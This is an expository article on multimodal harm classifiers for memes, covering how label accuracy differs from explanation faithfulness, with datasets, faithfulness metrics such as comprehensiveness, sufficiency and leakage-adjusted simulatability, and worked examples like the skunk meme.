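# Label accuracy and explanation faithfulness in multimodal harm classifiers

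## Multimodal harm classifiers and the explanations they give

A multimodal harm classifier is a machine-learning model that takes an image with its text, or a video, and labels it harmful or not harmful. Most research on these models concerns memes, which are images with short text laid over them. Social media companies use similar automated systems to remove posts or send them to human moderators. Many newer classifiers also explain each label by highlighting words and image regions or by writing a few sentences. Developers have mostly trained and evaluated these models on their labels. A model that labels accurately may still give explanations that have little to do with how it produced the labels. Whether improving label accuracy increases or reduces the faithfulness of the explanations is an empirical question.

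Memes are hard to classify because text and an image that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In a mild example from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020), the compliment "love the way you smell today" becomes an insult when it is laid over a photograph of a skunk. With roses instead of the skunk, it is a compliment again. Kiela and colleagues call such minimally changed, harmless versions "benign confounders", and they put many of them into their dataset so that a model using only the text or only the image would do badly. Their text-only model still reached 62.8% accuracy on a test set where guessing gives 50%. The best model that used both text and image reached 69.5%, and trained human annotators reached 84.7%. Models have improved a great deal since 2020, but the text-only result still shows that a classifier can get many labels right without combining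 text and image, even on memes chosen to prevent this.

### The datasets and their human reasons

This research often uses four collections of memes. The Hateful Memes dataset of Kiela and colleagues defines hate strictly, as an attack on people based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability. By that definition the skunk meme is mean but not hateful. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used the wider notion of harm and released HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) added a set on US politics, and the two sets are now called Harm-C and Harm-P. Their definition covers anything that could harm a person, an organisation, a community or society, including by causing emotional disturbance, so an insult can qualify. MAMI, described in *SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Fersini, Gasparini and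 colleagues, 2022), covers misogyny. PrideMM, from *MemeCLIP* (Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2024), covers the LGBTQ+ Pride movement.

| Dataset | Memes | Labels beyond harmful or not | Written human reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 10,000 | Target group and type of attack, added later by other researchers | For 3,228 hateful memes, in the separate HatReD dataset |
| Harm-C | 3,544 | Degree of harm, type of target | None |
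| Harm-P | 3,552 | Degree of harm, type of target | None |
| MAMI | 11,000 | Shaming, stereotype, objectification, violence | None |
| PrideMM | 5,063 | Target, stance, humour | None |

The finer labels partly indicate why a meme is harmful, and researchers often use them as a rough check on a model's reasons. Their reliability for this purpose depends on how much the annotators agreed. On MAMI, agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.58 on whether a meme is misogynous and only 0.34 on the type of misogyny. On Harm-C and Harm-P, by contrast, the annotators agreed more about whom a meme harms than about whether it is harmful.

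Only HatReD supplies reasons in sentences. *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) describes how four native English speakers wrote them. The annotators saw memes already labelled hateful, along with the characteristic under attack, the type of attack and names that an image-recognition service had matched to the picture. They wrote 3,304 reasons, following a template that names the group and then states what the meme implies about it. On a sample of 1,200 memes, the reasons received a high average score for relevance, 4.81 out of 5, but the annotators were rating one another's work.

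In October 2025, *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still described HatReD as the only open dataset of hateful memes with human-written rationales. HatReD has two limits that affect most of the work built on it. It has no rationales for harmless memes, and its rationales record why a person finds a meme hateful, not why a particular model flagged it.

### Three designs

The oldest design still in use joins an encoder to a classification head. The encoder turns the image and the text into vectors, and the head, a small network, turns those into a probability for each label. In MemeCLIP, for instance, Shah and colleagues keep the encoders of CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and train only light layers on top. *DARC-CLIP* (2026) presents a more recent classifier of this kind and tests it against MemeCLIP on PrideMM. These classifiers output only a label, which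 is known as direct detection, so any explanation has to come from an additional method. The explanation is usually an attribution, a score for each word or image region that says how much it contributed to the prediction.

Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed research from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining multimodal models built on attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input. Most of the explanations reused those weights, and the methods for evaluating them were largely unsystematic. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, objects to the common practice of scoring image and text separately. For the skunk meme, a heat map over the animal and a highlight on "smell" would look sensible together, but they would look the same if the prediction had depended on the text alone.

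A post-hoc explainer is a second model, trained to put a finished classifier's predictions into words. The classifier's weights stay frozen, so training the explainer cannot raise or lower the classifier's accuracy. In *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), the classifier's encoder produces a vector for the meme, the head turns the vector into a label, and a small language model uses the same vector to write the explanation. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues had to start from explanations written by people, since nobody has a record of the classifier's real reasons. An explainer that learns only from those may write explanations that fit the meme but don't reflect the classifier's reasons, so they add further training terms to prevent this.

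The newest design uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and generates text. Such a model can do direct detection by answering yes or no. In explain-then-detect, the term Mei and colleagues use, it writes a rationale first and the label after it. With $x$ for the meme and the prompt, $e$ for the rationale and $d$ for the label, the model with parameters $\theta$ draws

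$$e \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad d \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid e, x).$$

Because the rationale comes before the label, it can influence the label, unlike a post-hoc explanation. But the second expression still contains $x$, so the model has access to the meme when it produces the label, and the format does not require the label to depend on the rationale.

### Four properties that can fail separately

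A predicted label is correct if it matches the annotators' label. Label accuracy is the share of correct labels across a test set, and the F1 score is used where one class is much rarer than the other. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the prediction. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to people or resembles a reason that a person gave. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A rationale is grounded if the facts it states are present in the image and text.

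If annotators have labelled the skunk meme harmful under the wider definition, a good rationale would be that the skunk turns a compliment about someone's smell into an insult.

Suppose a classifier labels the meme harmful and gives this same rationale, but the label depends only on the word "smell", which appeared mostly in insults in the training data. The classifier would still label the meme harmful if roses replaced the skunk. The explanation is therefore unfaithful, even though the label is correct, the skunk is in the image, and people find the rationale convincing. Reading the output can't reveal this, so someone has to change the input and check whether the label changes.

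The same classifier could instead give the explanation "the text contains the word 'smell'". The label is still right, and the explanation is faithful and grounded. It lacks only plausibility, since no moderator would accept it as a reason. For debugging the classifier, it is the more useful of the two explanations because it exposes the shortcut.

Grounding alone fails when a mistake about the image affects the decision. Suppose a rationale mentions a skunk with its tail raised to spray, but the tail in the photograph is down. If the model internally represented the tail as raised, and the label depended on that, the rationale accurately reports what drove a correct prediction. It will also persuade anyone who does not check the tail, even though it is false about the image.

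A classifier may also combine the skunk image and the sentence as a person would, then label the meme harmless, with the explanation that a joke about body odour is only light teasing. That explanation can be faithful, grounded and quite reasonable even though the annotators rejected the label.

Researchers do not always use these names in the same way. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) break each rationale into small factual statements and compute the share that the image supports. They sometimes use the word faithfulness, but this share measures grounding. They also compare the target, type or stance named in the rationale with the annotators' labels, which catches cases where a meme is correctly flagged as harmful but the rationale names the wrong victim. This second check is closer to plausibility because it measures agreement with human annotation.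 Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to measure, since nobody can directly observe what produced a prediction. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### Why a correct label is not enough

Explanations can help moderators work faster if they are specific. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. Some posts came with no explanation, some with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and some with tags on the words that named the target and expressed the attack. Naming the rule had no measurable effect on speed, but the tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no loss of accuracy. The posts were text only, and the correct explanations came from human annotators, not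 from a model. To imitate a model's mistakes, Calabrese and colleagues included two kinds of error: 10% of the posts were harmless but presented as violations, and another 10% broke the policy but had wrong explanations. The remaining 80% had correct explanations. The experiment therefore shows that specific, mostly correct explanations can speed up moderation, but it did not test how moderators respond to a model's explanations when these are convincing but unfaithful.

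When a post is removed, the actual reason matters more to the user than a good one. In a case before the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner Meta, a user had posted a version of the "two buttons" meme about denial of the Armenian genocide. Facebook removed it and told the user that it broke the rule on cruel and insensitive content. After the user appealed, the company decided that its hate speech rule was the proper basis. Glamsham's *Oversight Board overturns Facebook’s decision to remove comment* reports that the company did not tell the user about this change. The Board ordered the post restored, with a majority finding that it fell under the exception for content that condemns hatred. In another Oversight Board case, Meta removed a cartoon because it matched an image in a bank of banned content, then upheld the removal on appeal under a different policy.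 Neither dispute was about a classifier's written rationale, but they show how a user can end up arguing against a reason that is no longer, or never was, the actual basis for the removal.

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. According to Logora's *Statement of reasons*, the statement must include the facts and circumstances relied on and whether automated means were used. Taken literally, "relied on" implies a requirement close to faithfulness, because a justification written afterwards, even a sound one, would not be a list of the facts the decision relied on.

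### Trading off and coming apart

Two properties trade off if improving one lowers the other when all else is held fixed. They are separable if one can change while the other stays the same, rises, or falls. Separability is the weaker claim, because it means only that one property does not reliably indicate the other, and a system can still have both.

An experiment that could show a trade-off keeps the model, data and training budget the same and varies only the pressure towards faithfulness. In its simplest form the training loss is

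$$L(\lambda) = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{faith}},$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises unfaithful explanations and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. Researchers would train at several values of $\lambda$, with several random seeds each. If faithfulness climbs and accuracy drops as $\lambda$ grows, the two trade off over that range. If both climb, they do not, although a trade-off may still appear at larger weights. The size of the drop matters too. The Harm-C test set has 354 memes, so at 70% accuracy the standard error from sampling alone is about 2.4 percentage points, and a loss of one point there means little.

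Two classifiers with equal accuracy and clearly different faithfulness would be enough to show that the two properties can vary separately. So would a set of changes that all raise accuracy but raise faithfulness in some cases and lower it in others. Wang and colleagues report this second pattern for grounding, using the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On Harm-C, a method that first converts the meme into text raised accuracy over plain prompting from 66.4% to 72.0%, while the share of supported facts fell from 73.3% to 63.9%. On PrideMM, a model trained to crop and inspect the image raised accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6%, and the share of supported facts rose slightly, from 75.7% to 77.5%. The methods differ in far more than their emphasis on labels, so the fall on Harm-C is not evidence of a trade-off. It does show that accuracy could not have been used as a proxy for grounding in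 these tests, but these figures do not measure faithfulness.

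## How faithfulness is tested

Every test of faithfulness is indirect. Some tests change the input and check whether the label responds as the explanation implies. Others check whether the explanation helps someone predict the classifier's behaviour. The same explanations can pass one test and fail another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

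### Removing the evidence, or keeping nothing else

Two of the most widely used measures come from a benchmark for text classifiers that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built from seven existing datasets. Let $p(\hat y \mid x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its own predicted label $\hat y$ for the full input $x$, and let $R$ be the evidence that the explanation points to, such as a few words or an image region. Then

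$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability from removing the evidence, and a large fall suggests that the classifier relied on it. Sufficiency is the fall from removing everything else. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the evidence alone was nearly enough. Some papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), define sufficiency the other way round, so that higher is better.

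Suppose two classifiers each give the skunk meme a probability of 0.90 for the label "harmful", and both explanations highlight the skunk and the word "smell". A researcher blanks out the highlighted parts, then restores them and blanks out the rest.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "harmful", full meme | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Highlighted parts removed | 0.35 | 0.85 |
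| Only highlighted parts kept | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Both classifiers gave the same label, confidence and explanation, so label accuracy cannot distinguish them. But only the first depended much on what its explanation highlights. The second must have relied mostly on something else, perhaps a typeface common among the harmful memes in its training data.

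Many attribution methods score every word instead of selecting a few, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues average the results of removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also report the score for words ranked at random, which is an important check. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, ranking words by the classifier's attention weights gave a comprehensiveness of 0.080, compared with 0.072 for random ranking. LIME, which estimates each word's importance by feeding the classifier many altered versions of the text, reached 0.223. All three rankings were for the same classifier, so its accuracy was identical.

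*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends both measures to written rationales in tasks that combine images and language. A written rationale does not list the pixels and words to remove, so applying the measures requires a rule for deciding which parts of the input it refers to. For "the skunk turns a compliment into an insult", the evidence presumably includes the skunk and the whole caption. If the rule picks out only the skunk, a faithful rationale may get a poor score.

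### Evidence that overlaps, and evidence that works only together

For multimodal models, Agarwal proposes running the keep and remove tests on one modality at a time, leaving the other unchanged. To measure how much a model depends on a whole modality, the tester replaces it with a neutral reference, such as a blank image or empty text. Changing one modality at a time can give misleading results in two common situations.

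In the first, image and text carry the same information. For example, a meme might pair a photograph of a placard bearing a hateful slogan with a caption that repeats the slogan. A classifier might give a harm probability of 0.90 for the full meme, 0.88 for either part alone and 0.10 for a blank input. Removing either the caption or the placard lowers the probability by only 0.02, so an explanation that highlights the caption would look unfaithful, although the classifier may well have used it. The dependence shows only when the tester removes both.

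In the skunk meme, by contrast, the picture and caption are harmful only together. Suppose the classifier gives 0.90 for the full meme and 0.10 for the caption alone, the picture alone or a blank input. Removing either part then lowers the probability by 0.80. An explanation that mentions only the skunk gets an excellent comprehensiveness score even though it omits the caption, which matters just as much. Its sufficiency score, also 0.80, shows that something is missing, which is one reason to report both measures.

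Running the classifier on all four combinations distinguishes the two situations. With $p_{TI}$ for text and image together, $p_T$ and $p_I$ for each alone and $p_0$ for neither, the interaction is

$$p_{TI} - p_T - p_I + p_0.$$

The interaction term is $+0.80$ for the skunk meme and $-0.76$ for the placard. A positive value means that the image and text together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that their effects overlap. Separate heat maps for image and text do not include this term.

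Agarwal's criteria also work poorly for a classifier that ignores the image. Any highlight on the image passes the keep test because the full text is still there. The highlight correctly fails the remove test because removing it doesn't change the prediction. But an accurate explanation, which would highlight nothing in the image, fails the remove test too. The criteria work best for classifiers that use both modalities.

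### Inputs the classifier has never seen

Removing evidence can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a meme with a grey rectangle over the skunk and a gap in the caption. The classifier may then lose confidence because the input is odd, not because the evidence mattered, so the score depends partly on how the tester removes evidence. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) replaced words with a mask token when testing BERT, a text encoder, and with a padding token when testing Qwen3-4B, a generative language model. BERT saw mask tokens throughout its pre-training, so the same test may disturb the two models to different degrees.

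One remedy is to retrain the classifier on inputs with the evidence removed, so that gaps are no longer unusual. DeYoung and colleagues chose not to do this. A drawback of retraining is that it produces a new classifier, while the explanation was about the original one. Comparing the results with those from random removal takes less computation and helps somewhat, because random gaps are unusual too.

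Replacing the evidence with something natural, such as the skunk with roses, sometimes works better for memes because the altered meme looks like any other. But each swap tests only one contrast, and someone has to find a suitable replacement for every meme.

### Predicting the classifier from its explanation

A second type of test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. Researchers call this property simulatability and the observer, who can be a person or another model, the simulator. These tests suit written rationales because they don't require anyone to decide which pixels a sentence refers to.

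The obvious weakness is that a rationale can simply give the answer away. From "this meme is harmful because it is offensive", anyone can predict the label "harmful" without learning anything about the classifier. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage and correct for it in two steps. They first measure how much the explanation improves on the simulator's guess from the input alone. They then sort the examples by whether the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, and give the two groups equal weight. With $\hat e_i$ for the explanation of example $i$, $k_i = 1$ if it leaks the label and $k_i = 0$ if not, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the simulator predicts the output correctly,

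$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples in each group.

The correction changes the results substantially. On questions about everyday knowledge, one model's explanations let the simulator predict its answers 92.3% of the time, against 90.1% for explanations written by people. After the correction, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, meaning the model's explanations gave the simulator no detectable help.

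Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time on the everyday-knowledge questions and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They do not consider leakage a flaw, since a good reason for a label usually reveals it. But *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that very frequent leakage can overwhelm the adjustment. At a rate of 97%, half of the final score depends on the 3% of explanations that don't leak. The leakage rate for harm classifiers would probably be close to this, because they often have only two labels, and a rationale that names a group and describes the insult to it makes the label fairly clear.

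Hase and colleagues also tried training on this measure, which makes their experiment a small test of whether accuracy suffers. With $p_\phi$ for the simulator's probability, one version rewarded the model for each explanation by

$$r_i = \alpha\, p_\phi(\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i) - (1-\alpha)\, p_\phi(\hat y_i \mid \hat e_i),$$

so that an explanation earned more if it helped alongside the input and less if it gave away the label by itself. Training with this reward was unstable. A version that passed the simulator's error back to the model through gradients worked better, but it changed the adjusted score significantly in only one of four comparisons. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of them, and the largest change was a drop of 3.4 points ($p = 0.13$). The experiment therefore found no trade-off, but the training did so little for the explanations that a trade-off had little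 chance to appear.

More recent studies use large language models as simulators, but a capable simulator can ignore the explanation and do the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this on text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They chose examples so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, simulators given the task description and class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations produced small gains for three of the four simulators.

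Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 0" stops the simulator from doing the task directly. Poché and colleagues then replaced the explanations with only the name of the predicted class. This empty explanation beat every concept-based method, because it told the simulator what "Class 0" stood for. They recommend including such a baseline in every such test, along with many cases that the classifier gets wrong.

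### Asking a model what it would answer without the image

Vision-language models allow a more direct test, because they can answer questions about their own behaviour. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (September 2026), Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim asked ten such models how their answers depended on each input, then changed the inputs to check what the models had said. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open-weight models.

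The test has two versions. In the first, the model receives both inputs, answers, and predicts what it would have answered from each input alone. The researchers then run it on each input alone. In the second, the model receives one input, answers, and predicts what it would answer if it also had the other. It must also indicate whether the input it has is enough to settle the question. The researchers then supply the missing input. In both versions, they compare the model's predicted answers with its actual answers, so the test does not depend on whether any of those answers are correct.

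The four tasks differ in how the inputs relate. In one, the model identifies a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, which often contribute different information. Two others give the model each mathematical problem as both text and an image, so either should be enough. In the fourth, the model answers questions about a driving scene from six camera views. The researchers split these into two sets of three, and only one set contains the decisive view.

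The models greatly underestimated how much the missing input would matter. Each figure below is the median over ten models and both choices of missing input.

| Task | Answers the model expected to change | Answers that changed | Share of changed answers where the model had said its input was insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Parity of a function | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
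| Maximum flow in a graph | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

More answers changed than expected in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and none changed in the other two. The models flagged insufficient input too rarely, but they were usually right when they did. On the film genre task, the answer changed in a median of 77.6% of flagged cases.

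The first version of the test is closer to what a moderator would want to know about a meme. When the models classified film genres, neither input alone reproduced the answer they gave with both inputs in 38.0% of cases, but their explanations indicated this in only 14.3%. The explanations indicated that the text alone was decisive in 48.8% of cases, when this was true in 25.5%. If a harm classifier had the same tendency, its explanations would often attribute a decision to the caption alone when it also depended on the picture. Javadov and colleagues did not test memes, so applying their results to them is a guess.

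Several details of the design could have inflated the gap. The prompts included a hint that repeating the current answer was normal when the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this hint for two of the models, the median share of film-genre answers that the models expected to change rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. But across four alternative wordings, actual change still exceeded expected change in 52 of 64 cases. Asking for a self-report also changed some answers by itself. When the researchers used the same prompt format on both sides of the comparison, the median share of film-genre answers that changed was still 71.0% or 60.6%, depending on the format. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but actual change does seem to exceed expected change.

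A more basic objection is that these tests measure only self-consistency. Javadov and colleagues accept this objection, which they attribute to Parcalabescu and Frank. A model might correctly predict that it would call the skunk meme harmless without the picture, yet give a rationale unrelated to how it combined picture and caption. It would pass the test, but its internal process would remain unknown. The objection is much weaker when a model fails the test. A statement that the picture made no difference is wrong if the label changes when the picture is removed, whatever happened inside the model.

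The driving task also bears on plausibility. When an account singled out one set of cameras, that set contained the annotated evidence 97.3% of the time for the models' stated accounts and 86.9% of the time for accounts based on which set reproduced the model's answer. A model can apparently cite the right evidence even when its answer did not depend on it.

### How far the tests agree

Papers on multimodal harm classifiers often introduce their own measures, such as the visual evidence and safety attribution scores in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, the counterfactual consistency score in *CAuSE* and the conditional decision entropy in *ExPO-HM*. Their results would be easier to compare if different measures usually agreed. The evidence on whether they do comes mostly from work on text.

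Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, trained hate-speech classifiers in several ways on English and Portuguese posts in which annotators had highlighted the offending words. They scored each classifier's attention weights on hard and soft forms of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The hard form removes words completely, while the soft form scales down each word's internal vector in proportion to its attribution. For example, in the soft comprehensiveness test, the vector of a word with an attribution of 0.3 shrinks by 30%. The correlations below are across the differently trained classifiers.

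| Measures compared | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Hard comprehensiveness and hard sufficiency | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency | −0.67 | −0.90 |
| Hard and soft comprehensiveness | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Hard and soft sufficiency | −0.46 | −0.21 |

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, so the negative correlations in the first two rows mean that classifiers that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other. Muscato and colleagues therefore seem mistaken in describing these correlations as a trade-off between the two measures.

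The last two rows show the disagreement, which is between hard and soft forms of what is supposed to be the same measure. On the English posts, the classifier with the worst hard sufficiency score (0.293) had the best soft score (0.092), and the classifier with the best hard score (−0.033) came eighth out of ten on the soft one. These correlations are imprecise because there are only about ten classifiers per language, and the attention weights may not have been faithful in the first place. Still, choosing a different way to remove words could reverse a paper's ranking of training methods.

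Measures for written explanations also disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two published faithfulness measures to explanations that language models had written. The two measures could disagree enough to change which explanations counted as the most faithful.

Even a trustworthy faithfulness score may not show whether an explanation is useful for a given purpose. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues studied whether explanations help spot predictions that depend on a person's race, gender or religion, which matters for moderation. They measured the bias in a prediction by replacing the words for one group with those for another and recording how much the probability changed. They then checked whether attribution methods gave the group words high scores when the bias was large.

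Wang and colleagues found no clear link between this ability and faithfulness. For BERT, DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network, was the most faithful method on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured bias. Plain attention weights were far less faithful, but their correlation with bias was 0.62. The contrast was even sharper for occlusion, which removes one word at a time and records the change in the prediction. When the researchers kept only the size of each word's effect and ignored whether it raised or lowered the probability, comprehensiveness fell from 13.16 to 0.79, while the correlation with bias rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.66.

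The faithfulness scores may still be right. As Wang and colleagues note, comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the attributions of all the words, while their bias test covers only the words that name a group. The faithfulness tests also delete words, whereas the bias test swaps them. A platform that wants to use explanations in bias audits would have to test them for that purpose, even if they are faithful.

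### Similarity to human reasons, and the opinion of a judge

Many papers on written rationales compare the model's text with a human-written reference or ask a language model to grade it, instead of using either kind of test. Both methods are easy to run and can give some evidence of plausibility, but neither examines how the classifier reached its decision.

Hase and colleagues observe that when a model disagrees with the human label, it gets a higher similarity score if its explanation supports the human label instead of its own. For example, a classifier that labels a meme harmless when annotators labelled it harmful would score higher by explaining why the meme is harmful. In their experiments, BLEU, a standard measure of overlap in wording, did not correlate with leakage-adjusted simulatability. On the sentence-pair task, two models had almost identical BLEU scores of 19.5 and 19.4,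 but their adjusted scores were −15.8 and 4.3, which means the first model's explanations made its behaviour harder to predict.

Highlighted words show the same pattern. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights generally agreed with human highlights better than LIME did, but scored lower on comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187). *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* points out a contradiction in using human highlights as a gold standard, since explanations that resemble them may not score well on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. People highlight what they find persuasive, but a classifier may have learned to rely on something else.

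A human or language-model judge usually sees the meme, the label and the rationale. None of these shows how the classifier would have responded to a different meme. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate whether highlighted words reflected what had influenced a classifier. The raters could only guess from the text, and they often disagreed. Ratings can also depend on something other than faithfulness. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, whether an explanation revealed the label best predicted how highly people rated it.

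Language models have also been asked to judge a related question, whether a hate-speech prediction relied on bias or stereotypes, and the results depended heavily on the judge. Wang and colleagues had two models judge 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B itself flagged only 86, which were on average less biased than the rest (0.065 against 2.59 on the word-swapping measure). GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better. The predictions it flagged averaged 4.42, and the others averaged 2.35. Flagging the half of the predictions with the highest gradient-based attributions on the group words produced a much larger gap, 5.02 against 0.09. Unlike the judges, this method used information from inside the classifier.

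## Why training on labels leaves the explanation open

The usual training loss for a harm classifier compares its predictions with the annotators' labels. It does not measure which words or image regions led to a prediction, so classifiers that use different evidence can have the same loss.

### From the label back to the input

In an encoder classifier, the encoder turns meme $x_i$ into a vector, and the head turns that vector into a score $z_i$. The probability of harm is $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$. With $y_i = 1$ for a harmful meme and $y_i = 0$ for a harmless one, the standard loss over $N$ training memes and its gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$ are

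$$L_{\text{label}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient in many small steps. The factor $p_i - y_i$ is the error on one meme. Once a classifier gives a harmful meme a probability of 0.99, the error is only −0.01 and the meme has almost no further effect on the weights, whether the 0.99 came from the caption, the picture or both. Further training therefore does little to make a classifier use the pictures if it has already fitted the labels from captions alone.

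Suppose a classifier gives each meme the score $z = at + bv$, where $t$ summarises the text and $v$ the image. Suppose also that $t$ and $v$ both equal 1 in every harmful training meme and −1 in every harmless one. The loss then depends only on the sum $a + b$. The weights $(a, b) = (4, 0)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 4)$ all give the same probabilities on every training meme. A gradient-based attribution would credit the text alone in the first classifier, both equally in the second, and the image alone in the third, and it would be faithful to the classifier in each case.

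In this example the starting values decide the outcome, because plain gradient descent gives $a$ and $b$ the same update at every step and the difference between them never changes. Starting values also matter in real networks, which are far more complicated. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of randomness in training deep networks and finds that the initial weights had the largest effect on how stable the explanations were. Some networks with nearly identical performance relied on different input features. The study used attribution methods to detect this, so part of the variation may come from the methods.

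Testing on new memes from the same source does not solve the problem, because they probably contain the same coincidences between text, image and label. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on such held-out data. These models may behave very differently on data from other sources.

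### An example with 100 memes

Suppose a dataset has 50 harmful and 50 harmless memes, and no caption appears in both groups. A text-only rule could flag the captions that appear on harmful memes. A combined rule could flag a meme when its caption and picture together insult someone. Both rules label all 100 memes correctly and can bring the loss close to zero.

If we replace ten of the harmless memes with new ones that put the captions of ten harmful memes over inoffensive pictures, such as roses instead of the skunk, the text-only rule scores 90. It must give the same label to two memes that share a caption, so it gets one meme in each pair wrong. The combined rule still scores 100. The loss now differs too, because a text-only classifier can do no better on each pair than assign both memes a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per meme. With 20 such memes in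 100, its average loss can't fall below about 0.14.

Other rules can still reach 100, however. A classifier could keep its list of 50 captions and memorise the ten inoffensive pictures as exceptions.

| Rule | Correct, no shared captions | Correct, ten shared captions |
|---|---|---|
| Caption list | 100 | 90 |
| Caption list with ten memorised pictures as exceptions | 100 | 100 |
| Caption and picture together | 100 | 100 |

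The rule with exceptions uses the image, but it contains no information about the pictures in the harmful memes, so it would flag any listed caption over a new harmless picture. A faithful explanation would have to mention the caption list, even though the rule's score is perfect.

### What benign confounders rule out

The benign confounders that Kiela and colleagues put into Hateful Memes create pairs of this kind. Some have a new picture, like the skunk meme with roses. Others keep the picture and change the text, for example to "skunks have a very particular smell". (Papers disagree on the names. In *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), an "image confounder" keeps the image and changes the text.)

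In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful ones for which annotators found two kinds of harmless version, one with a new picture and one with new text. Each kind makes up another 20% of the set. A further 10% are memes that are hateful through text or image alone, almost always text, and the last 10% are unrelated harmless memes. Only the versions with a new picture reuse hateful captions, so an ideal text-only rule could still reach at least 80% accuracy.

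Real text-only classifiers do much worse, because they have to infer from the training captions which new captions are hateful. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), the best fine-tuned classifier limited to text or image alone reached a macro-F1 of 0.53 on Hateful Memes, against 0.80 for a system with both. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes.) The gap is good evidence that the stronger system uses both text and image on at least some memes, but it doesn't show which ones.

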